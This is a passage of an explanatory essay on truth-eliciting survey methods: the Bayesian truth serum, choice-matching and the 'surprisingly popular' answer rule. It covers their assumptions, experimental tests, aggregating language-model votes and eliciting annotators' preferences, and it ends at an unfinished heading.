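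In the best-known of these studies, as Discover describes it, Ross asked college students whether they would walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board that said "Eat at Joe's". *False Consensus Effect* (2025), a short web summary, reports that those who agreed estimated that 62% of others would agree too. Those who refused estimated that 67% would refuse, and so only 33% would agree. Both groups thought they were in the majority, so at least one was wrong.

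The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that such a gap need not be a mistake. A student asked about the sandwich board knows one student's answer, their own, and that answer is some evidence about the rest. Suppose the student starts with no idea how many people would agree, and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives an expected share of two-thirds if the student's own answer is "yes" and one-third if it is "no". The students' actual estimates of 62% and 33% are close to these figures, though real students presumably had some idea of what their classmates were like.

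By this argument, projection is an error only when people give their own answer more weight than one answer deserves. Some people do seem to do this. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* describes the effect as reliable across 115 hypothesis tests and says that it persists even after people receive accurate information about others. Someone who has seen hundreds of other people's answers should learn almost nothing more from their own.

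Prelec's rule also requires people to realise that those with the opposite view tend to expect others to share it too, which the sandwich-board estimates do not establish. A student who expects 62% to agree must think that other people will predict less than 62%. If the student assumes that everyone will predict 62%, "yes" will look no more surprisingly common than "no", and the information score will give little reason to choose either.

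### What the guarantee assumes

Prelec assumes an infinitely large sample and respondents who reason by Bayes' rule. Respondents must all start with the same beliefs about how views are distributed, which economists call a common prior, and adjust them based only on their own view. Two respondents must therefore end up with the same expectations if and only if they hold the same view. The researcher does not need to know these beliefs. As in peer prediction, respondents must also care only about their score.

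*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper, shows what can go wrong in a small sample. In its example, there is a 70% chance that 80% of people have a "high" opinion of something and a 30% chance that only 10% do. Someone with a high opinion expects another person to have a high opinion with probability 0.764, while someone with a low opinion expects this with probability 0.339.

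With only three respondents, a person with a high opinion expects a total score of −0.450 for honesty and +0.298 for reporting "low". This happens because Prelec's version for finite samples smooths the actual shares so that none is zero. A respondent's answer is compared with only one other person's answer at a time, so the smoothed share of "high" can only be one-third or two-thirds. If that other person also has a high opinion, the share is two-thirds, but they predicted 0.764. If they have a low opinion, the share is one-third, but they predicted 0.339. "High" looks less common than predicted in both cases.

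Witkowski and Parkes calculate that, with an unlimited sample, honesty scores 0.191 and lying scores −0.243. They treat the expected share of 76.4% as certain. Allowing for both possible shares changes the scores to about 0.13 and −0.33, so honesty still scores higher. It is hard to say how large a sample is enough, because that depends on the respondents' prior beliefs, which the researcher doesn't know.

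In a sample of any size, someone who predicts 0% for an answer that others choose gets a score of minus infinity. A single zero also makes the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer zero, so the people who chose it could get an infinite score. A researcher therefore has to limit predictions, perhaps to between 1% and 99%.

A person's own view must also be evidence of other people's views, as in peer prediction. If everyone already knows the true shares, both answers score $\ln 1=0$. Cvitanić and colleagues give the example of gender, whose distribution people know in advance, and suggest asking about gender and favourite drink together. If people do not know how the two are related, their own combination is informative even though their gender alone is not.

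The truth serum's least realistic assumption is that people with the same view have the same expectations. Lehmann notes that public datasets from similar studies often show respondents with very different prior beliefs. Researchers who use the truth serum could easily check the assumption from the predictions they collect, but he found no study that reported doing so.

### Other equilibria

In Prelec's infinite sample, honesty is the only *strict* equilibrium, apart from relabellings in which, for example, everyone swaps "yes" and "no". In a strict equilibrium, anyone who alone changes their answers lowers their own expected score. The result doesn't cover equilibria in which someone could change their answers without lowering their score, and Lehmann notes that some dishonest equilibria of this kind give respondents at least as high a score as honesty does.

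Suppose every annotator says "no" and predicts that everyone else will too. The actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so everyone scores zero. Honest annotators also average zero when $\alpha=1$, so as a group they lose nothing by all saying "no", and they can skip the reading. The formula does not determine what a lone "yes" would score, because its actual and predicted shares are both practically zero. The researcher has to set a rule for that case, and could choose one that rewards the lone "yes".

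A smaller $\alpha$ also helps. The average score of honest respondents is

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar x_j\ln\frac{\bar x_j}{\bar y_j},$$

which is positive if $\alpha$ is below 1, unless the group's predictions were exactly right. Unanimous respondents still get zero. With $\alpha=0.5$ and the shares from the first example, honesty would be worth 0.014 points per person, which is not much of a reason to read carefully.

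As with peer prediction, annotators can also be in equilibrium if they all take the question to be about what users would like.

### Versions for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes's own rule works with as few as three people, but only for questions with two possible answers. Respondents still give an answer and a prediction. The company then scores each annotator using two colleagues:

1. It takes the first colleague's prediction of how many people will say yes.
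2. It raises this prediction if the annotator said yes and lowers it by the same amount if the annotator said no. The amount is the prediction's distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.
3. It treats the adjusted figure as a forecast of the second colleague's answer and grades it with the quadratic rule. The annotator's own prediction is graded separately in the same way.

If an annotator who prefers the blunt reply could learn the first colleague's taste, the annotator would have all the colleague's evidence plus one more "yes", and would expect "yes" to be more common than the colleague does. Raising the colleague's prediction therefore moves it toward the annotator's own belief. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss depends only on the distance between the forecast and that belief, so the annotator wants the adjustment that ends up closer. In the three-person example where Prelec's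 rule rewarded lying, the expected score for the answer is now 0.79 for honesty and 0.664 for lying. Scores are never negative.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the idea to more than two answers with a simpler formula. Respondents earn a bonus only if their answer matches that of a randomly assigned peer, and the bonus is 1 divided by the share of people the peer predicted would give that answer. For example, the bonus is 5 if the peer predicted 20% and 2 if the peer predicted 50%. Respondents earn a separate payment for accurate predictions.

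In their example, the possible answers are 0, 1 and 2. Someone whose honest answer is 0 thinks that a peer will answer 0 with probability 0.3, 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.3. Agreement pay would lead this person to say 1. But a peer whose honest answer is 1 predicts a share of 60% for it, so a match on 1 pays little:

| Report | Chance of a match | Peer's prediction for that answer | Expected bonus |
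|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The rule works if the people who would honestly give an answer expect it to be at least as common as anyone else does. Radanovic and Faltings call this the self-predicting condition. The condition can fail if people believe that others are biased in a particular direction. They prove that with three or more answers, any scheme that pays separately for the answer and the prediction needs some such condition. They also prove that if the company collects only answers and doesn't know what respondents believe, no payment rule can guarantee honesty, even when the self-predicting condition holds. A practical drawback is that the bonus for matching on a very unexpected answer can be enormous.

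A later proposal, in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014), drops the extra condition and still allows small groups and more than two answers. It penalises people who give the same answer but make different predictions. Cvitanić and colleagues object that this version has dishonest strict equilibria with higher payoffs than honesty.

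### Choice-matching

Their own method, choice-matching, makes people share the results of everyone who gave the same answer. Respondents answer the question and then predict how the answers will be distributed, and a proper scoring rule grades the predictions. Each person's pay is

$$\lambda S+(1-\lambda)\bar S,$$

where $S$ is the score of the person's own prediction, $\bar S$ is the average prediction score of the *other* people who gave the same answer, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. If nobody else chose one of the possible answers, the person gets zero.

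An annotator who prefers the blunt reply and expects 25% to say yes thinks 25% is the best possible prediction. They also believe that others with the same taste will predict 25%, and that people who prefer the polite reply will predict 18.75%. They should therefore say yes to share in the better predictions. With the logarithmic rule, they expect $\bar S$ to be −0.562 if they say yes and −0.574 if they say no. The difference is small because the two groups' predictions are close.

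Choice-matching works with a finite sample and any number of possible answers, as long as there are enough respondents. Most respondents can skip the prediction question and receive only $\bar S$, because the number who must answer it is only two more than the number of possible answers. Cvitanić and colleagues also prove that if people with the same view behave alike, the only strict equilibria are honest answers and relabellings of them. If two groups give the same answer, nobody chooses at least one of the options and everyone gets zero, so nobody would lose by switching to an unused option.

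Cvitanić and colleagues do not require people with the same view to have identical expectations. The scoring still rewards honesty if people's expectations are closer to those of others who share their view than to those of people who don't. With the logarithmic rule, they measure closeness by relative entropy, the expected loss in score from using someone else's prediction in place of one's own.

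### Same taste, different beliefs

Preferences are a hard case for all of these rules, because people who like the same thing may know very different things about the public. Suppose two annotators both prefer the blunt reply. One has only their own taste to go on and expects 25% of annotators to say yes. The other has spent a year reading complaints about rude chatbots and expects 10%. Both think that the group will predict 20%. Treating these expectations as certain for simplicity, Prelec's information score gives:

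| Annotator who prefers the blunt reply | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Expects 25% to say yes | +0.223 | −0.065 |
| Expects 10% to say yes | −0.693 | +0.118 |

The second annotator does better by lying. With two possible answers and these simplified beliefs, the best answer is the one whose popularity the respondent thinks the group underestimates. The respondent's own taste affects which answer is best only by shaping that belief, and a year of reading complaints can easily shape it more.

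Conversely, an annotator who prefers the polite reply may suspect pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately think. If they believe that a taste for bluntness is more common than people admit, they should say yes. The company would then record a preference for bluntness that the annotator doesn't have, and pay them extra for reporting it.

Prediction-based choice-matching does not solve the problem. The annotator who expects 10% is closer to the people who predict 18.75% than to those who predict 25%, and expects a higher $\bar S$ from saying no (−0.354) than from saying yes (−0.398). Cvitanić and colleagues mention a related difficulty with a survey about occupations, where respondents may claim to be labour economists if they think labour economists are good at predicting the answers.

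How much this matters depends on whether expectations differ more between people with different tastes than among people with the same taste. In the sandwich-board study, the two groups' average estimates were 29 percentage points apart, a gap large enough to exceed a fair amount of disagreement within each group. In the blunt-reply example, the gap was only about six points, and differences in what annotators know about users could easily shift their estimates by more than that.

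Cvitanić and colleagues also describe a version of choice-matching that requires no predictions and is better suited to questions about preferences. A firm that wants honest ratings of a trial product asks people to choose a gift from a list of existing products and to rate the trial product. Each person receives either the gift they chose or, with some probability, the gift chosen by someone who gave the same rating. People who expect others with the same opinion of the trial product to share their taste in gifts have a reason to rate it honestly, whatever they believe about the public.

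For annotators, the gifts could be subscriptions to chatbots that reply in different styles. Someone who likes blunt replies would want to be grouped with others who do, even if they knew most users preferred something else. The company would still have to find gifts that people with different tastes choose differently. And if annotators thought one group knew more about which chatbots were good, they might give that group's answer to get a better subscription.

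## Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Researchers designed the Bayesian truth serum and similar payment rules to get honest answers from individuals. The answers must still be combined into a decision, usually by majority vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed an alternative to majority vote that uses the same answers and predictions as the truth serum but doesn't pay for them. The researcher picks the surprisingly popular answer, the one whose actual share of the votes most exceeds the share respondents predicted. The method assumes honest answers and is meant to find the right one even when most people are wrong.

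### The Philadelphia question

Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, and those who said no expected to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predicted many "yes" votes. The actual share was lower than the average prediction, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer. When people were asked whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state, 68% wrongly said yes, but the average prediction was 89%.

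An example from Prelec and colleagues shows why this works. It compares two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. In the first, 90% of people would say yes, and in the second, 60% would. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so fewer people say yes than predicted.

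If people start out thinking the two worlds are equally likely, those who say yes put the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 60% and predict that 78% will say yes. Those who say no put it at 20% and predict 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, well above the 60% who actually say yes. If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be about 77% and the actual share 90%, so the rule would correctly choose "yes".

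More generally, let $a$ be the share of people who choose the correct answer in the actual world, and $b$ the share who would choose that same answer in the other world. Someone who gives the actual world a probability of $p$ predicts a share of

$$pa+(1-p)b=a-(1-p)(a-b).$$

This is less than $a$ whenever $a$ is greater than $b$ and the person is not completely certain. People choose an answer when their evidence favours it, and such evidence is more common in the world where the answer is true, so $a$ is greater than $b$. The share of people who choose the correct answer is therefore higher than the average predicted share, unless everyone chooses it.

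### Why confidence is not enough

Another way to help an informed minority is to give more weight to confident people. Prelec and colleagues show that this can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct versions of the Philadelphia question and of a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
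| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence ratings are identical for the two questions, so any method that uses only those will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The predictions differ because people have different background beliefs about the two cities.

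### What the rule assumes about people

The proof assumes a very large sample of people who share the same background beliefs and know how the vote would split in each world. The rule still works if people predict the vote only for the world they think more likely, because those who are right predict accurately and those who are wrong underestimate the vote for the correct answer. People who find the task too hard and predict an even split push the result toward the majority's answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites further evidence that people's own answers shape their predictions, as in the sandwich-board study.

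A more serious problem arises when a minority is wrong but knows it is a minority. Suppose 10% of people believe that the moon landings were staged and correctly predict that 10% will say so, while everyone else predicts 3%. The average prediction is 3.7%, so "staged" is the surprisingly popular answer. The theory excludes this case by assuming that everyone interprets evidence in the same way. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec said that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. But small groups can also share a mistake, and the rule cannot distinguish a shared mistake from shared knowledge.

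Respondents could also manipulate the result by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum's payments to discourage this.

### The original tests

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, each with two possible answers:

| Questions | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 50 on state capitals | 51 MBA students at MIT |
| The same 50 | 32 Princeton students |
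| The same 50 | 33 members of the MIT community |
| 80 true-or-false trivia questions | 39 online workers |
| 80 skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists, who each saw 60 |
| 90 artworks, worth more or less than $30,000 | 20 MIT graduate students with no art training |
| The same 90 | 20 art professionals |

Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The paper reports 290 items with confidence ratings, although the three studies it lists as collecting those ratings had only 210 items in total.

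Choosing the surprisingly popular answer reduced errors by 48% on state capitals, but only by 14% on trivia. For most of the trivia questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

The majority was also unusually likely to be wrong on both sets of questions. The capitals questions always named the state's largest city, which often isn't the capital. For the trivia, the researchers used pilot surveys to choose questions that the majority would get wrong about half the time. On a more ordinary set of questions, the majority would make fewer mistakes for the rule to correct.

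The art study shows how the rule can help when everyone shares the same cautious assumption. Expensive artworks are rare, so someone who doesn't recognise a work sensibly guesses that it is cheap. A vote counts this assumption once for every person who makes it. An average art professional had about a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

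### Predicting games and elections

Later tests asked people to predict future events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi collected predictions for all 256 regular-season games of the National Football League (NFL) in 2017. They mainly analysed predictions from online workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about football, about 18 a week on average. They first reported that the rule picked 174 winners, slightly more than these workers' most common predictions did. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrected a coding error that had affected this result. The rule had picked 170 winners, slightly fewer than the 172.5 for the most common predictions, with ties counting as half.

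In one of their examples, the rule overturned a large majority because of a two-point gap. Only 22% of the workers thought the Cleveland Browns would beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction for that share was 20%. The rule therefore chose the Browns, but the Steelers won. With so few respondents, a gap that small could easily come from one person's vote or from small errors in the predictions.

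Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further studies with 205 students, 309 online workers and 111 people recruited mostly from basketball and betting forums. They registered their plans in advance, though they departed from them in the basketball study. They also used quizzes to identify people who knew the subject well. The percentages of correct predictions were:

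| Events and forecasters | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 NFL games, all students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| Same games, best quiz scores | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| 110 US election races, all workers | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Same races, self-described experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| Same races, best quiz scores | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| 465 professional basketball games, whole sample | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

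The rule did best among people who had shown they knew the subject, but in the football study it beat the majority by only two and a half games. Among self-described experts on politics, it did clearly worse than the majority. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The website FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts were more accurate than any of the crowd methods in all three studies.

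A small advantage is hard to detect. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents, and the rule's lead over majority voting was statistically significant in only about 40% of them. The rule may also help less with forecasts than with trivia, because it can recover only what somebody in the group already knows. Some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows who will win a football game before it is played.

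### From two answers to a ranking

With more than two possible answers, several of them can do better than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore give each answer $k$ the score

$$V(k)=f_k\sum_i\frac{g_{i\mid k}}{g_{k\mid i}},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$ and $g_{i\mid k}$ is the share that those people predicted, on average, for answer $i$. The answer with the highest score wins. In the Philadelphia example with equally likely worlds, "no" scores $0.4\times(1+0.66/0.22)=1.6$ and "yes" scores $0.6\times(1+0.22/0.66)=0.8$. The people who said no gave the truth a probability of 80%, while those who said yes gave it 40%. The scores have the same two-to-one ratio, so choosing the higher score means choosing the answer of the people who would be least surprised by the truth. This requires people who choose an answer to give it a higher probability than those who choose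 another answer do.

A ranking can be treated as a single answer, but ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and nobody can predict the share of votes for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) introduced a method that uses only partial votes and predictions. Combining the two gave significantly better results even when each was no better than random guesses.

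In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) released a much larger dataset of this kind, with 12,384 responses from 1,152 online workers in the eastern United States. The workers saw four or five items at a time and put them in order or picked the top ones. They judged countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. In most versions, they also predicted other participants' most common ordering or most popular choices. The researchers then combined the answers into a ranking of all 50 or 36 items in each subject.

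They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one unrelated to the truth and −1 for one that is exactly backwards. The table compares two ordinary voting methods with and without the predictions. Copeland orders items by how many others they beat head to head, and Maximin goes by each item's worst head-to-head result. The figures are averages over the three subjects:

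| Workers gave and predicted | Items | Copeland, votes only | Copeland, with predictions | Maximin, votes only | Maximin, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full order, full order | 50 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Top item, top item | 50 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Full order, full order | 36 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Top three, full order | 36 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
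| Top item, top item | 36 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The second question helped a lot when people predicted a full order. When they named and predicted only a top item, it helped under Copeland but slightly hurt under Maximin. Hosseini and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains as consistent across formats and voting rules.

Hosseini and colleagues also call the votes "preferences" and suggest using the data to train reward models. But workers judged which painting sold for more, not which one they liked, and all three subjects have a factually correct order. The researchers acknowledge that they assume a single true ranking for each question. Their results are good evidence that predictions can help recover facts from a crowd, but they don't show what predictions add when people report their own preferences.

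### Combining language models' answers

Developers sometimes put the same question to several language models and take the majority's answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the surprisingly popular rule would do better. The researchers calculated predictions from how often each pair of models had given particular answers across many questions, rather than asking the models to predict one another's answers.

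In a simulation with 10,000 two-option questions and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority voting got 85.1% right and the surprisingly popular rule only 79.9%. Ai and colleagues explain that the rule corrects a systematic bias in what human crowds believe. They think capable language models have less of this bias, so correcting for it introduces more errors than it fixes.

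They illustrate the loss with four models, two that are always right and two that guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two good models always agree, so each one's answer strongly predicts the other's. The right answer therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and the rule chooses the guessers' wrong answer. It penalises the good models for agreeing predictably, even though they agree because they are both right.

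Ai and colleagues' alternative, the inverse surprisingly popular rule, calculates how many votes an answer would have been predicted to get if each model had given a *different* answer, then chooses the answer whose actual votes most exceed that prediction. In the tied example it picks the right answer, and in the simulation it got 90.5% right, about the same as the best single model. With four real models, it beat majority voting by smaller margins, 73.3% to 72.2% at predicting the preferred reply in the UltraFeedback dataset and 90.0% to 89.3% on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

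These results do not refute the original rule, because they used a different kind of prediction. A person who knows about Harrisburg can predict that other people will get this question wrong, but a correlation calculated over thousands of questions does not show which ones others will get wrong. Ai and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options, so the models' calculated predictions could not reflect a shared leaning toward one answer, such as people's assumption that a famous city is the capital.

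### Matters of taste

Suppose 40% of annotators prefer reply A, but on average they predict that 70% do. Reply B is then the surprisingly popular answer. Annotators overestimate support for A by 30 percentage points, but this does not show that B is correct or that the people who prefer A are mistaken. Here B also has the majority, so a simple count would choose it too. If 60% had preferred A, with the same average prediction, the rule would still have chosen B, the reply most annotators liked less.

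The argument from two worlds no longer supports that choice when the question is purely one of taste. In the Philadelphia example, the worlds differ in whether an answer is true, and the vote helps show which world is real. With a question of taste, the worlds differ only in how many people like A. If the possibilities are 40% and 80%, a surprisingly low vote for A shows that the figure is 40%, but the researcher could have learned that by counting the votes. The predictions still help researchers find out what people misjudge about one another, and researchers have used them in several surveys to find majorities that underestimated their own size.

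A preference question has a fact behind it if something other than the respondents' votes could show that an answer is wrong. "Which reply will more users choose?" has one because the company could show both replies to users and count their choices. An annotator who has spent a year reading complaints about rude chatbots may know something that colleagues don't, like a person who knows about Harrisburg, and the rule could help the company find that knowledge. "Which reply do our guidelines favour?" also has a fact behind it if the people who wrote the guidelines can settle it.

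When the question is "Which reply do you prefer?", by contrast, each annotator's preference is a fact about that annotator, and the share who prefer a reply is a fact about the group, but neither makes one reply correct for everybody. In Coyne's terms, the rule could suit annotators who supply evidence about something else. It would defeat the purpose of giving annotators authority, because it can overrule their votes.

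Prelec and colleagues say that the rule could also help panels judge artistic merit. That depends on whether merit is something informed people can detect or just a name for what they like. Their art study doesn't settle this, because they tested the rule only on market prices. They also asked participants to rate each work thumbs up or thumbs down and to predict how many others would give it a thumbs up, but they did not use those answers in the paper.

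Expectation-based answers also make the rule's choice hard to interpret, because the vote share and the average prediction alone don't show whether it matches what most annotators prefer. Suppose that, of two replies to the novelist, 60 of 100 annotators prefer the blunt one, but 20 of those 60 choose the polite one because they think users will like it. The blunt reply gets 40 votes. If the average prediction was 30%, the rule chooses the blunt reply, which most annotators do prefer. But the company would see the same 40% and 30% if everyone had answered honestly and only 40 annotators preferred the blunt reply. In that case, the rule would choose the blunt reply even though 60 annotators preferred the polite one.

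## Experiments: do truth-scoring payments change what people say?

Testing whether the Bayesian truth serum makes people answer honestly is complicated because a truth-serum survey usually differs from an ordinary one in three ways. Researchers tell respondents that honest answers earn more, pay them according to their scores, and ask them to predict how others will answer. Any of these could change what people say, but the theorems concern only the payment. Researchers also need some idea of the true answers to know whether a change is an improvement.

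### Claiming to recognise things that do not exist

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, solved the second problem by using foils, which are items the researchers invented. They showed people names and terms, such as authors, films and scientific words, and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were foils. Anyone who claims to recognise a foil is wrong, whether they are lying, careless or thinking of something else.

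Their first experiment had 133 participants on two university campuses. The researchers told some of them that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty, and that the top third of scorers would get $25 each. They asked the others to be honest and gave $25 to a third of them at random. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The second experiment, with 117 students online, raised this bonus to 25 cents. It also paid people in the truth-serum groups for their score on each item and showed them the payment immediately. Everyone in both experiments answered the prediction questions, so those cannot explain the differences in the percentage of items that people claimed to recognise:

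| | Neither incentive | Bonus for claiming | Truth serum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, invented items | 20 | 42 | 14 | 14 |
| First experiment, real items | 58 | 71 | 57 | 57 |
| Second experiment, invented items | 24 | 55 | 13 | 16 |
| Second experiment, real items | 58 | 77 | 54 | 56 |

The truth serum reduced false claims and cancelled most of the effect of the bonus. People claimed almost as many real items as before, so they were not just saying no to everything. In the first experiment, the truth-serum groups also spent almost a minute longer on the survey, which suggests that they were being more careful as well as more candid. The truth serum did not eliminate sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth-serum group still claimed to know the invented term "interjunction", presumably because it looks like "interjection". Weaver and Prelec also list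 "capacitance" as an invented item, although it is a real term in electronics, so some of the claims they counted as false may have been true.

The formula can favour false claims when many people make them. In the first experiment's truth-serum group, claiming to recognise a foil scored −0.99 on average and denying it scored +0.34. Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for the group that had only the bonus for claiming, which claimed 42% of the foils. There, a false claim would have scored +0.23 and a truthful denial only +0.08. This is consistent with the theory, under which honest answers score best when other people answer honestly.

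### The promise or the payment

Nobody in the first experiment saw a score until the end, so people were responding to a promise that honesty would pay. Lehmann calls making such a promise without explaining the formula the "intimidation method", and compares it to telling people they are attached to a lie detector. He argues that most experiments on the truth serum have tested this promise rather than the formula, and that the promise would work just as well without one. The promise is also stronger than the theory supports, because researchers can't guarantee that everyone else will be honest.

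In a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, which Lehmann describes, online workers reported their own coin flips and dice rolls and earned more for reporting heads and high numbers. Promising them truth-scoring payments made them exaggerate less, and showing them their scores as they went along added little. The scoring formula itself can hardly explain the improvement, because one person's coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's.

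Some evidence suggests that the payments matter too. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, the share of foils claimed by people who had both incentives fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. Perhaps the bonus tempted them at first, and then they noticed that false claims lost them money. People with the truth serum alone claimed few foils from the start and showed no such trend.

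In the third experiment, Weaver and Prelec dropped the promise, the request for honesty and the prediction question. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier respondents, and paid them using fixed scores from the second experiment. Overall, they claimed 19% of the foils, compared with 24% in the earlier experiment's control group and 13% in its truth-serum group. In the last quarter of the survey, they claimed fewer than either group, though only the difference from the control group was statistically significant. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that the payments work. The sample was tiny, and the comparison groups came from an earlier experiment.

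What those 27 people learned may not apply to questions about taste. They could learn that claiming to know unfamiliar names loses money, and avoiding such claims is also honest. But suppose annotators compare many pairs of replies and see after each pair what both answers earned. If bluntness is repeatedly more popular than predicted, annotators who prefer politeness will learn that answering "blunt" earns more, and so learn to misreport their taste.

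Paying people by truth score does seem to work better than asking them to promise honesty. In the fourth experiment, all 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the foils, compared with 21% for those who had the truth serum and saw their payments after each item. Every participant had either the oath or the truth serum, so we can't tell whether the oath helped at all.

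### Donations and opinions

Foils work because researchers know the true answer to a recognition question. For a preference, the nearest equivalent is what people choose when the choice has consequences. In their fifth experiment, Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on donating $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, so that everyone kept the $4 if a majority voted against donating, 44% voted to donate. When it was hypothetical, 76% did. Two more groups voted hypothetically under the truth serum, one of them after practising on the recognition task, and 47% and 50% voted to donate.

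Some of the hypothetical votes to donate were probably expectation-based answers, which people gave because supporting the arts looks generous. The truth serum seems to have removed most of them, so this experiment is the most relevant of the five for anyone collecting preferences. But the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, and the people who voted hypothetically without the truth serum did not have to predict the vote. The formula's actual payments can't explain the shift. In the truth-serum group that hadn't practised, a vote to donate scored +0.35 and a vote against scored −0.10, so the formula paid more for the answer that had become less common.

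Barrage and Lee ran a similar experiment with students in 2010 and found a smaller effect. According to Lehmann, 40% voted to donate when the donation was real, 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% under the truth serum. Simply warning people about this bias worked as well. The truth serum affected only women and people with no experience of such studies.

Choice-matching, which pools the results of people who give the same answer, has also been tested on preferences. In 2022, Zawojska and Krawczyk asked residents of Warsaw how much they would pay for new solar panels, and separately how they would split a donation budget that included reforestation. People under choice-matching said they would pay more for the panels than people with no incentive, but nobody had to pay, so it is unclear which answers were closer to the truth. The method also depended on people believing that those who would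 pay more for panels would give more to reforestation. Lehmann reports that only 54% believed this, while 25% believed the opposite.

Most opinions don't have even a hypothetical price to compare with. In 2021, Schoenegger put seven questions from experimental philosophy to an online sample, including one on whether torture is morally permissible. The truth serum changed the pattern of answers to four of them. The change could have come from the extra money or from the prediction questions, so Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the study with 706 people in the UK and four sets of rules:

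| Group | Bonus | Prediction questions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | After all seven questions |
| Extra money | £1 for the top third on an unexplained "quality score" | After all seven questions |
| Prediction | None | With each question |
| Truth serum | £1 for the top third, with the promise that honesty pays | With each question |

The truth-serum and control groups did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions, though one narrowly missed the threshold of 0.007, with a p-value of 0.007006. Schoenegger and Verheyen reused the same seven questions in this follow-up and changed only one answer scale. Lehmann says the questions were different, which could have helped explain the lack of a significant result. The study was planned to detect what researchers conventionally call a small effect, so an even smaller one remains possible.

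A few other pairs of groups did differ. For example, the prediction group's answers differed from the control group's on one question, in an unplanned comparison. Schoenegger and Verheyen take this as weak evidence that thinking about other people's answers can change one's own. The evidence is very weak, because their main test treats one group's answers as a fixed standard and doesn't account for chance variation in them. When they ran tests that allow for chance in both groups, they found no significant differences between any two groups.

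In a 2022 study by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, the truth serum likewise did not change what people said about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. When the researchers preselected an answer, people under the truth serum were slightly less likely to keep it, which looks more like extra care than greater honesty.

### Admitting to misconduct

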